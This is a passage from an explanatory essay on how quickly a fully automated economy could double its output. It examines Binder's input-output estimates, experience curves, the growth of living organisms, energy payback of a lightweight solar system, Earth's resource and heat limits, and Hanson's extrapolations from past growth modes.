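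Later doublings take less time than the first. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If the economy saves 30% and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and the second is still incomplete by the end of year ten.

Saving more than about 70% hardly shortens the transition, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment saves only a few months, since people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing. Under emergency use, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

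A real transition would have no central planner. AI Frontiers describes investors outbidding one another for machine tools and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before. The model leaves out the time investors would need to recognise the opportunity. It also starts from today's mix of industries, although companies would probably have built many robots and data centres before full automation arrived.

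### Faster production without new technology

Today's production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and capital grows slowly. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow with methods chosen for speed, using only technology that exists or once existed. He starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes emergency use of plants, construction as fast as the best examples so far, and no time lost to permits, and then changes the methods in several ways.

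An automated factory needs no offices, canteens or personnel department. Removing the buildings and services that exist only for human workers, and a tenth of the cost of things like vehicles with driver's cabs, raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. Most of the increase comes from removing offices. Binder is most confident in this change.

Bringing average plants closer to the best ones adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder counts only about a third of this gap, since the rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. He also assumes half the gain comes from saving labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

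Switching to cheaper, less durable equipment would raise growth more. Hanson also considers such equipment the better investment in a fast-growing economy. At its upper limit, this change alone would raise growth from 0.68 to almost 0.85. But the limits for each type of equipment are engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

Companies could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, which would make labour-intensive methods attractive again. He considers the size of this effect very uncertain, because economists have only measured how companies respond to small wage changes, and this would be a fall of over 90%.

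American tables going back to 1947 show that the growth rate the economy could reach with free labour has more than halved over seven decades, because companies replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people but used less capital per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across the years and used his model to choose the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

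| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, fastest construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing built for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also better plants, less durable equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, nothing built for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better plants and less durable equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

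The fourth row is easier to defend than the last because it uses only goods that Binder can compare by weight or energy, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours of electricity. The last row also relies on sales adjusted for inflation. But even a tonne of metal isn't always the same product after 70 years, and some of the capital that plants have added since 1947 reduces pollution, a benefit that a comparison by weight doesn't measure.

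None of these rates accounts for depletion or consumption. With the saving rule from Binder's main table, the rate of 1.28 a year would fall to about 0.79, a doubling in 11 months. The rates also rely on fossil fuels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, switching to electricity from today's solar panels cuts the rate without human-serving capital from 1.15 to 0.48, because power plants then take longest to pay for themselves. A solar-powered economy therefore can't get close to doubling in six months, even with better methods elsewhere, unless solar power becomes much quicker to reproduce.

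### Other countries, prices and fixed technology

To check the American data, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 OECD countries, assuming that labour is free and that plants run as much as they do now. Germany has the lowest growth rate, at 0.39 a year, while France's is 0.68. He excludes Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. The other countries average 0.54 a year, which implies a doubling time of 1.3 years.

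The comparison across countries makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of American statistics explains the fast growth. But it is only a partial test, because the countries are mostly rich and use similar methods. The data also matter a lot, since the results for Germany and France differ by a factor of 1.7.

A change in prices alters the units in which the tables measure production, but not the physical production itself. This matters because the tables record dollars instead of tonnes, and prices would change enormously in an automated economy. In the two-industry example, suppose the price of steel doubles. A dollar of machinery then uses up $0.80 of steel, and a dollar of steel requires only $0.75 of machines. The economy now makes equal dollar amounts of both, but a dollar of machinery still requires $1.75 of machines in total, and growth is still 0.47.

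The American rate rises as the industry data become more detailed, from 0.54 with 45 industries to 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. Coarse tables make growth look slower because they average products that a growing economy needs with others it could do without. Other simplifications make growth look faster. The capital data leave out land, and the model assumes that doubling the number of factories, mines and power stations always doubles output, apart from a separate adjustment for depletion. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, although American factories buy many parts and machines abroad.

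Binder describes his main estimate as conservative because it holds technology fixed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the sharp fall in research productivity undercuts forecasts in which research speeds up further research. That objection does not apply to Binder's estimate, because growth in his model does not depend on research.

But his estimate does require one very large advance. It assumes that machines can already do every job in production, at a known cost, and calculates what the existing industrial base could do with them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder commented that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the von Neumann rate is the fastest an economy can grow, and its actual growth depends on what its owners decide.

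### Whether chip production could keep up

Advanced chips are the hardest case for this method. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that they would limit growth and doubted that higher spending could quickly expand an industry so complex, with such long lead times. Chips might hold back the economy only after it had doubled several times and used up its early reserves of computing.

Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chips, even if expensive, make up only a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs. A long lead time also doesn't prevent growth, because companies can start more chip factories earlier. His numbers support this for an economy that already has the right mix. At a growth rate of 0.59, equipment that takes two years to start work costs about three times as much as equipment that starts at once. The economy could afford that for an industry that accounts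 for around 1% of output.

The transition is harder to judge, because nobody would have started building chip factories early without expecting to need them. Even if processors are a small share of total cost, robots stand idle without them. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't examined this in detail and that his model could miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry. The 71-industry version can't show whether production of the most advanced chips could expand as fast as electronics overall.

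His reply also assumes that an artificial worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, he thinks the cost could slow growth considerably, but that cheaper AI would soon remove the problem. Older chips are easier to make in large numbers and could run much of a robot's basic machinery, so a shortage of the most advanced chips would mainly limit the computing robots use to see, plan and make decisions.

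## How short a doubling physics and biology permit

With today's technology, an automated economy would double about every one to two years. Better technology would shorten this, but researchers can't measure machines that don't exist yet, so they have extended past trends in production costs, looked at how fast living things multiply, and calculated how soon an energy system could produce as much energy as was used to build it.

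### Costs that fall as production grows

An experience curve describes learning by doing for a single kind of product: its unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. If costs halve after every n doublings, then multiplying production by a factor F changes the cost to

cost = starting cost × F^(−1/n).

If all of an economy's machines became half as expensive, their payback time would halve and the economy could double about twice as fast.

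Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so their essay for Forethought collects figures from other sectors.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
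| Robots (ARK Invest, an investment firm) | 1 |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The evidence varies in quality. ARK Invest published no raw data, and the figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure total research spending instead of units produced. Using them for robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

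Robot prices provide a rough check on the range. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have lately fallen by 40% a year. Yearly production of humanoids has doubled about every six months, so if their cost fell at that rate, it would halve after 2.7 doublings, near the middle of the range.

### From one year to a few hours

Davidson and Hadshar then extend the curve until Earth has no energy for more robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of that sunlight could run 10¹⁴ robots, or about 12,000 per person. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when their essay appeared in May 2025, so production could grow by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings.

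If robots double once a year at the start, the formula gives these results.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in the doubling time | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63-fold | 6 days |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 9 hours |
| 1 | a billion-fold | 0.03 seconds |

In the middle case, all 30 doublings would take a little over four years. The last row is absurd, since a robot can hardly pick up a part in 0.03 seconds, let alone build a factory, so at least one of these curves must flatten long before the end.

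The main weakness of the calculation, which Forethought acknowledges, is that it leaves out everything an economy has to build besides robots. Suppose robots and factory buildings each account for half the cost of expansion, and the economy initially doubles in a year. The cost of robots halves with every doubling of the economy, while the cost of buildings halves every ten doublings. After ten doublings, robots cost about a thousandth of their original price and buildings cost half of theirs. The economy then takes three months to double, compared with nine hours if buildings had become cheaper as fast as robots. If buildings never got cheaper, the doubling time could never fall below six months.

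Robots would make up far less than half the cost. In the fastest-growing mix that Binder calculated, they account for only 1.4% of output. The experience curves for construction, machinery and metals therefore matter much more than the one for robots.

Past curves also come from industries in which each doubling of production took years, which gave engineers time to test and redesign products. If production doubled every week, they would have far less time to do this, and some tests can't go faster, such as finding out whether a coating survives a year outdoors. However, Binder, writing in AI Frontiers, expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and they might learn more from each unit produced than people do.

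### Organisms that double in hours, days or weeks

The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. They grow from light, water, air and dissolved minerals, so they show that a complete solar-powered chemical factory can copy itself within hours. But an economy also needs to generate electricity for other machines, carry energy over long distances and form large, rigid structures, which these organisms can't do.

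Fruit flies have muscles, senses and a brain. At 29 °C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. By Forethought's simple count, two flies become 202 in eight days, which means a doubling time of a little over one day. Even if nine out of ten eggs died, a steadily growing population would double in just under two days.

Flies show that something with complex moving parts and some ability to respond to the world can copy itself quickly. But flies are weak, and nobody can reprogram their brains. Rats are stronger and far more capable, and Forethought uses them as a more cautious comparison. In good conditions a rat population doubles in about six weeks, according to a school biology textbook cited in the essay.

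Neither animal makes its own food. A rat colony that doubles every six weeks needs a grain supply that doubles just as fast, and growing that grain takes land and months of sunshine. The food is like the ready-made parts supplied to von Neumann's self-copying machine. An industrial economy has to make everything from ore, air and sunlight, so the doubling time of a well-fed animal leaves out much of the work the economy would have to do.

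One speculative way to combine the fast growth of small organisms with the strength of large machines is to breed a mass of small creatures and then turn them into large working bodies, much as metamorphosis turns a larva into a fly. These bodies could build ordinary mines and factories. This approach would avoid long supply chains at first, but the factories would still need time to make metals, chips and power stations.

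80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* suggests that a machine economy doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate, since some complex organisms can copy themselves in days. Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double.

Biology doesn't establish either figure as a firm limit. Machines might replicate faster than organisms, just as aircraft fly faster than birds, because natural selection doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible replicator. They might also be much slower, because they would have to build an industrial economy, which organisms don't. Living things show that something complex can double in days, but how fast an economy could double remains an engineering question.

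### Energy payback as a speed limit

Energy allows a more direct calculation, because every physical process uses it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that gets all its power from such panels must satisfy

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time.

With a payback time of ten days, it can't double faster than about once a week, even if everything except energy is free.

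Binder calculates a similar payback time for each sector in the American input-output tables. This is how long the sector takes to make the amount of its own product needed to duplicate its capacity, including what its suppliers use. The figures below assume that robots do all the work, plants run at emergency levels and companies build nothing for human workers.

| Sector | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with an all-electric, solar economy |
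|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 1 month | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Solar power is by far the slowest sector in the last column. Its payback time of 19 months (1.6 years) means a solar economy can't double in less than 13 months, and Binder's full model gives 17 months.

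The doubling time calculated from a single sector can also be far too short. With today's energy sources, the longest payback time for any one sector is six weeks, which would allow a doubling every four weeks, but the full model gives a doubling time of seven months. The single-sector figure for steel, for example, counts only the steel needed for new steelmaking capacity, while a growing economy also has to supply the machinery, buildings and power.

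### The least energy that materials require

Engineers can shorten energy payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. The first approach has a limit because making a metal from its ore means breaking chemical bonds, and the second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy this takes, however advanced the technology.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
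|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum energy required, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. More efficient plants usually need extra equipment, such as heat exchangers, which takes energy to build.

The minimum chemical energy needed to produce copper is below zero because most copper ore contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than separating the metal takes. In practice, producing copper takes a lot of energy because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal. The chemical minimum is therefore a poor guide to how cheap copper could become.

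The energy needed to make a kilogram of most bulk materials can fall only a few-fold, so large gains must come from using less material. For the same reason, experience curves for steel or aluminium can't continue through many halvings of energy use.

### A solar film built to last one year

Today's solar panels contain glass, frames and other heavy parts so they can survive outdoors for about 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

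Binder designed a minimal solar system with help from Claude. Its panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, including the staples. Two layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystals, generate the electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the plastic that protects them accounts for about half of the energy used to make the film.

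A square metre takes 4.08 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts on average over day and night, so it would repay its energy in

4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes much more energy, because power has to reach the factories, including at night. The table gives payback times in days for the whole system.

| Transmission distance | No storage | With storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
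|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

When the system includes storage and sends power 1,000 km, cables, pylons and other electrical equipment account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build it. Batteries save energy over long distances because they let the line carry a steady current. Without them, the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power.

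Several parts of the design don't yet exist in the form it needs. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but large panels are less efficient. The design assumes 25%, which is at the top of Binder's expected range. The panels would also have to survive a year outdoors behind moisture barriers a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and rust the metal as they discharge. Ore is almost free, but these batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90% but need about ten times as much material. The iron-air design also relies on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, although with a simpler catalyst the batteries would still return about 50%.

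These problems make the exact figure of 10.4 days doubtful. A payback time of a few weeks would be harder to dismiss, because the energy needed is spread over many parts. For instance, if the panels at 1,000 km took three times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise only to about 14 days.

### Factories and delays

The factories that make panels and cables also take energy to build. For example, building one aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules, and producing its yearly output of about 810 tonnes takes roughly 62 terajoules. Making 16 days' worth of aluminium therefore takes as much energy as building the cell.

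For a cell that runs for years, its construction hardly matters. In a fast-growing economy, most cells are new and have produced little. If the economy grows at a rate g per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/g days, so faster growth leaves less output to cover the cost of each factory. Adding up all 36 processes for the 1,000 km system with storage, Binder finds

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g.

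At the fastest possible growth, g is one divided by the payback time, which gives

154g² + 10.4g = 1, so g = 0.054 a day.

The system then doubles every 13 days. Without the cost of factories it would double every seven.

Delays raise this to 16 days. Even short ones matter at this speed, such as waiting for sunrise after finishing a solar field in the evening. Binder's four designs, with and without storage and at 0 or 1,000 km, give doubling times of 9 to 23 days. With up to 12 days of waiting and transport added at every step of the supply chain, the doubling times range from about ten days to a month.

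The assumed construction times are very short. Claude estimated that robots could build and start up most of the factories in two to three weeks, and the hottest ones in up to five weeks. If every factory took 168 days, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, the same equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days at 1,000 km with storage.

The factories are also lighter than present ones. With American industry's current equipment, Binder calculates a doubling time of 32 days before counting any delays. Combining that equipment with construction times of 168 days would give a doubling time of roughly two months. That is still much shorter than 13 months, and most of the improvement comes from the light, short-lived power system.

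### Why fast energy doesn't make a fast economy

These limits apply to the growth of one sector. If energy were free but every other industry kept its present methods, the fastest doubling time in Binder's model would fall only from seven months to about five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then hold growth back.

Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much once their equipment improves. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, which need long supply chains and very precise manufacturing. A physicist can estimate the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium from its chemical bonds, but has no similar way to calculate how quickly a chip factory could build another. The result of ten days to a month therefore removes one possible obstacle to very fast growth, but doesn't show that the whole economy could grow that fast.

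### Machines at the smallest scale

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the case for weekly doubling times and puts atomically precise manufacturing in the last phase of industrial growth. In this form of nanotechnology, tiny machines would build products by controlling the position of individual atoms.

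Smaller machines can copy themselves faster because they have more surface for their mass. A machine takes in materials and gives off heat through its surface. Halving its length cuts its surface to a quarter and its volume to an eighth, so it has twice as much surface for each gram it has to build. If material flows through each square millimetre at the same rate, the machine can copy itself in half the time. This is partly why bacteria multiply faster than rats.

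Nanotechnology that moved power across a country and stored it for the night would still need cables to carry current and batteries to hold energy in chemical bonds. It would therefore face much the same limits as Binder's solar power system and would double in weeks. Machines that used sunlight where they stood, and only during the day, would avoid most of these limits, and Binder can't rule out on energy grounds that they would double in several days. But nobody has built such machines, so this is a limiting case rather than a forecast.

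The order of events is uncertain too. Forethought places nanotechnology after robot factories but notes that growth could be faster from the start if AI systems developed nanotechnology early. They might need only a laboratory, or years of experiments with equipment that only a larger industry could supply.

### How many doublings Earth has room for

The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of power. If Binder's film covered all the land on Earth, it would deliver about 6,000 TW, or 333 times as much, which is only 8.4 doublings. Energy use would reach this limit in 8.4 years if it doubled every year, in under nine months if it doubled every month, and in 12 weeks if it doubled every ten days.

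Covering all the land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of it would still allow five doublings, because each halving of the area removes only one.

Some materials would run short earlier. The table shows how far known supplies would go if the minimal solar system provided all the world's power.

| Limit | Power at the limit | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium reserves | about 60 TW | 1.8 |
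| Iodine reserves | about 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin reserves | about 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Copper reserves | about 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| All known copper resources | about 1,700 TW | 6.6 |
| Film on all land | about 6,000 TW | 8.4 |

Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably now, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other perovskites could probably replace those that need caesium. Copper looks like a harder limit than Binder suggests. By his own figures, known resources would run out once panels covered a little over a quarter of the land, though he writes that copper would begin to run short only after they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

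These quantities cover one generation of equipment. Each part lasts only a year, so the economy would have to recycle nearly all its metals every year, even after it stopped growing.

Heat sets another limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If fusion or nuclear plants supplied 6,000 TW, they would add about 12 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, roughly three times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Waste heat from the power stations would add more. Solar panels use energy that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels absorb more sunlight than bright ground. If they absorbed an extra tenth of the light that falls on them, covering all the land with panels would add about 6 watts per square metre, again averaged over the planet.

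Industry could keep growing in space, but on Earth the small number of remaining doublings also limits how much it can learn from experience. Forethought's extrapolation allows 30 doublings because it starts from the few humanoid robots built so far. Steelworks, mines and power stations already exist in huge numbers, and they have about eight doublings left if their cumulative production grows only as much as world power use can.

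| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Doubling time after 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 16 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 1 day |

All three cases start from a doubling time of one year. If costs halve with every three doublings of production, as in the curve for the whole economy, growth would reach the land limit after 3.7 years, before doubling times had fallen to a month. To reach monthly doublings by the time it hit that limit, the economy would need costs to halve with every 2.3 doublings of production across all the important kinds of capital. If costs fell more slowly than that, the economy could double in weeks only if research improved its technology faster than production experience alone would.

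## Extrapolating from foraging, farming and industry

Physical limits allow an economy that doubles in weeks, but the main argument for expecting one comes from history. Growth in world output has sped up enormously at least twice, when foragers took up farming and when farming societies industrialised. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) estimates how fast output would double after another such change by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones.

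### Two million years of world output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so estimates of it start from population. Populations living near subsistence grow faster when income per person is higher. The economic historian Brad De Long used this relation to estimate past incomes from past population growth. Multiplying income per person by population gives total output, which Hanson measures by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

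Hanson's series has 54 data points. For the period before 10,000 BC, he replaced De Long's three population figures, all from one 1960 article, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. By 10,000 BC there were about four million people. Growing from 10,000 to four million takes 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years.

### Fitting the growth modes

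A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. The simplest way to combine several modes is to add them. A fast-growing mode can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, and then overtake all the others. With four modes, the sum fits the data with an average error of 1.8%.

One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no familiar period. It seems to be there only because growth sped up more gradually during the Industrial Revolution than a sum of two modes allows. Hanson therefore tries a second model, which combines the old economy x and the new economy y as

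(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity form. If a is 1, it is an ordinary sum. The switch to the new mode is more abrupt when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. This model needs only three modes and has an average error of 1.7%.

The table gives the results from the May 2000 version. Hanson compares foraging with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The growth in output is relative to what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

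| Model and mode | Doubling time | Largest mode since | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 420-fold | – |
| Sum: farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270-fold | 180-fold | 1 |
| Sum: unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| Sum: industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | 80-fold by 2000 | 1 |
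| Constant elasticity: foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 480-fold | – |
| Constant elasticity: farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Constant elasticity: industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | 590-fold by 2000 | 0.094 |

In the constant-elasticity model, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With these weights, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way from the foraging rate to the farming rate. The same portion of the transition from the farming rate to the industrial rate takes about 430 years, so in the model the world economy is now in the middle of that transition.

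Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. For example, better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farming. World figures also combine countries that industrialised at different times, which would make the transition look longer even if it was quick in each country.

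### The six-year doubling time behind the shortest estimates

Hanson estimates the next doubling time by dividing the present one by each past speed-up. This gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks in the constant-elasticity model and 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years in the sum-of-exponentials model. He prefers the constant-elasticity model and calls its estimate "remarkably precise".

The precision depends on the fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never sustained growth that fast. Hanson put the actual doubling time at about 15 years and explained the gap by saying that the transition to industry was unfinished, and that growth would move closer to the fitted rate as it continued.

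If we use the observed 15 years instead, industry was only 60 times as fast as farming, and the next doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. With today's doubling time of 22 years, industry is about 40 times as fast as farming, and the range would be five weeks to six months.

World growth since 2000 can be used to test the 6.3-year figure. The constant-elasticity model implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to almost 6% by 2026, so world output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The same equations give 40-fold growth for the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, so the model describes the years it was fitted to much better than the years since. The sum of exponentials gives growth of about 2.4-fold from 2000 to 2019,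 which is closer but still too high.

Growth has therefore not moved towards a six-year doubling time, so there is little reason to base an extrapolation on one. Using present growth instead of the fitted rate also makes the speed-ups look less regular, because the third falls from 140 to 40 while the first two stay at 150 and 250.

Three speed-ups are a tiny sample. Suppose their sizes are random draws from one distribution, and the logarithms of those sizes follow a bell curve. If the economy doubles every 22 years before the next speed-up, its doubling time afterwards has an 80% chance of falling between nine days and 17 months. This range assumes that another speed-up happens and that it resembles the earlier ones.

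### A week to a month

Hanson's published estimates have changed several times. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he sent to a mailing list in June 1998, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version of Hanson's paper (December 2000) gave a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and added that history only weakly suggests it. His essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) narrowed this to between seven and 16 days.

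The essay gives the real industrial doubling time as about six years and divides this by speed-ups of 150 to 300. The 300 comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the expansion of the universe, which seems a weak guide to economic growth. Without that comparison, and with 15 years instead of six, Hanson's speed-ups would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, as above.

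The popular article in IEEE Spectrum (2008) uses rounder numbers, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 for industry, and speed-ups of about 250 and 60. It concludes from these that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a range of about three weeks to three months.

Dividing six years by the same two speed-ups gives nine days to five weeks, which is close to the published range. Hanson may have used the fitted doubling time here too, although the article mentions only the 15-year figure. If so, the calculation is inconsistent, because industry is 60 times as fast as farming only if it doubles every 15 years.

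| Estimate | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| *Long-Run Growth Trends*, 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| Sum of exponentials, May 2000 | under 3 weeks to 4 years |
| Constant-elasticity model, May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, 2004 | 7 to 16 days |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month |
| IEEE Spectrum's figures, recalculated | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Same method with today's growth | 5 weeks to 6 months |

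A similar reading of history can also give a much longer doubling time. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) puts annual growth at under 0.01% for foragers, below 1% for farming societies and in single digits for industrial ones. Its forecast for the next era is double-digit growth, or a doubling time of one to seven years. That forecast moves up one digit rather than applying the measured ratios between past growth rates. Multiplying today's growth rate by 40, the smallest past speed-up, would give a doubling time of about six months.

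### When the next mode would begin

Hanson estimates when the next growth mode will begin by counting how many times the economy doubled in each earlier one. In IEEE Spectrum he gives nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so a new mode would already be overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the next mode would begin around 2075. That date requires the economy to double about every 11 years. At 22 years per doubling, the remaining six doublings would take until about 2140.

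The dates in Hanson's paper also vary widely. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode serves as the model. The constant-elasticity version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. If he counts only the growth of the industrial mode while it is the largest, the dates become 2067, 2075 or 2120. Three of these ten dates had passed before he published them.

A simple statistical model shows how little two completed modes reveal about the timing. Suppose a mode is equally likely to end during each doubling, however long it has lasted, and our only evidence about that chance comes from the doublings counted so far. With a standard neutral starting assumption, the probability that industry ends within the next n doublings is

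1 − (26.5 / (26.5 + n))²,

where 26.5 is the total number of doublings in all three modes. At present growth, the next century has room for between four and five doublings, which gives a probability of a little under 30%. There is an even chance that the industrial mode lasts for at least another 11 doublings, or more than two centuries. Evidence about AI could raise or lower these odds a great deal, but the historical pattern alone doesn't make a new mode likely this century.

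Before industry existed, the method would have predicted that the next mode would double every three to four years, because farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, it would have ended around AD 3200. Industry arrived more than a thousand years earlier and has grown several times more slowly than predicted.

Hanson tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The sum of exponentials predicts 35-fold growth, very close to the actual figure, while the constant-elasticity model, which he prefers, predicts only 22-fold growth. The industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models continue an existing mode but not whether they can predict a new one.

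### How sudden the change would be

Even if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, it would take only a few years, because the new mode grows so much faster. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives an example in which the world economy grows by 6% in 2040. The growth rate rises in 2041 by no more than a typical yearly fluctuation, then noticeably in 2042, to 8%. It then rises to 14%, 50%, 150% and, in 2046, 500%.

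The constant-elasticity model predicts the starting rate of 6% for 2040, which is almost twice the present rate, but how abrupt the change is doesn't depend much on the starting rate. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows from one person's subsistence income to the size of today's world economy in fewer than 40 doublings, or well under two years. The absence of such a sector today is therefore only weak evidence that none will appear in the coming decades.

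AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked how abrupt past accelerations were. It looked for doublings of world output that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier doubling, and found two. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. If the figures are right, the change to farming was sudden by the standards of its time, though a person living through it would hardly have noticed.

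### Bigger groups and similar numbers of people

*The Age of Em* uses the same history to predict other features of the next era. In its *Introduction*, Hanson compares the eras by the size of their communities and the number of people who lived in each.

| Era | Typical community | People born |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 20 to 50 | roughly 50 to 100 billion, including near-humans |
| Farming | 500 to 2,000 | roughly 50 to 100 billion |
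| Industry | 100,000 to 10 million | about 20 billion since 1750 |

Each community size is about the square of the one before, so the next would be about a trillion. From these comparisons and the growth rates, Hanson infers that the next era would have communities of that size, its economy would double in less than a month, and it would last a year or two. Most of its inhabitants would be brain emulations that think much faster than people, so the era would seem far longer to them.

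The pattern in community sizes depends on what counts as a community. Hanson uses villages for farmers and metropolitan areas for us, but farmers also lived in empires, and we also live in nations, some with 100 million people or more. Hanson himself calls the pattern mysterious and describes past eras as a weak basis for expectations. Even if the pattern is real, it isn't independent evidence for a doubling time of weeks.

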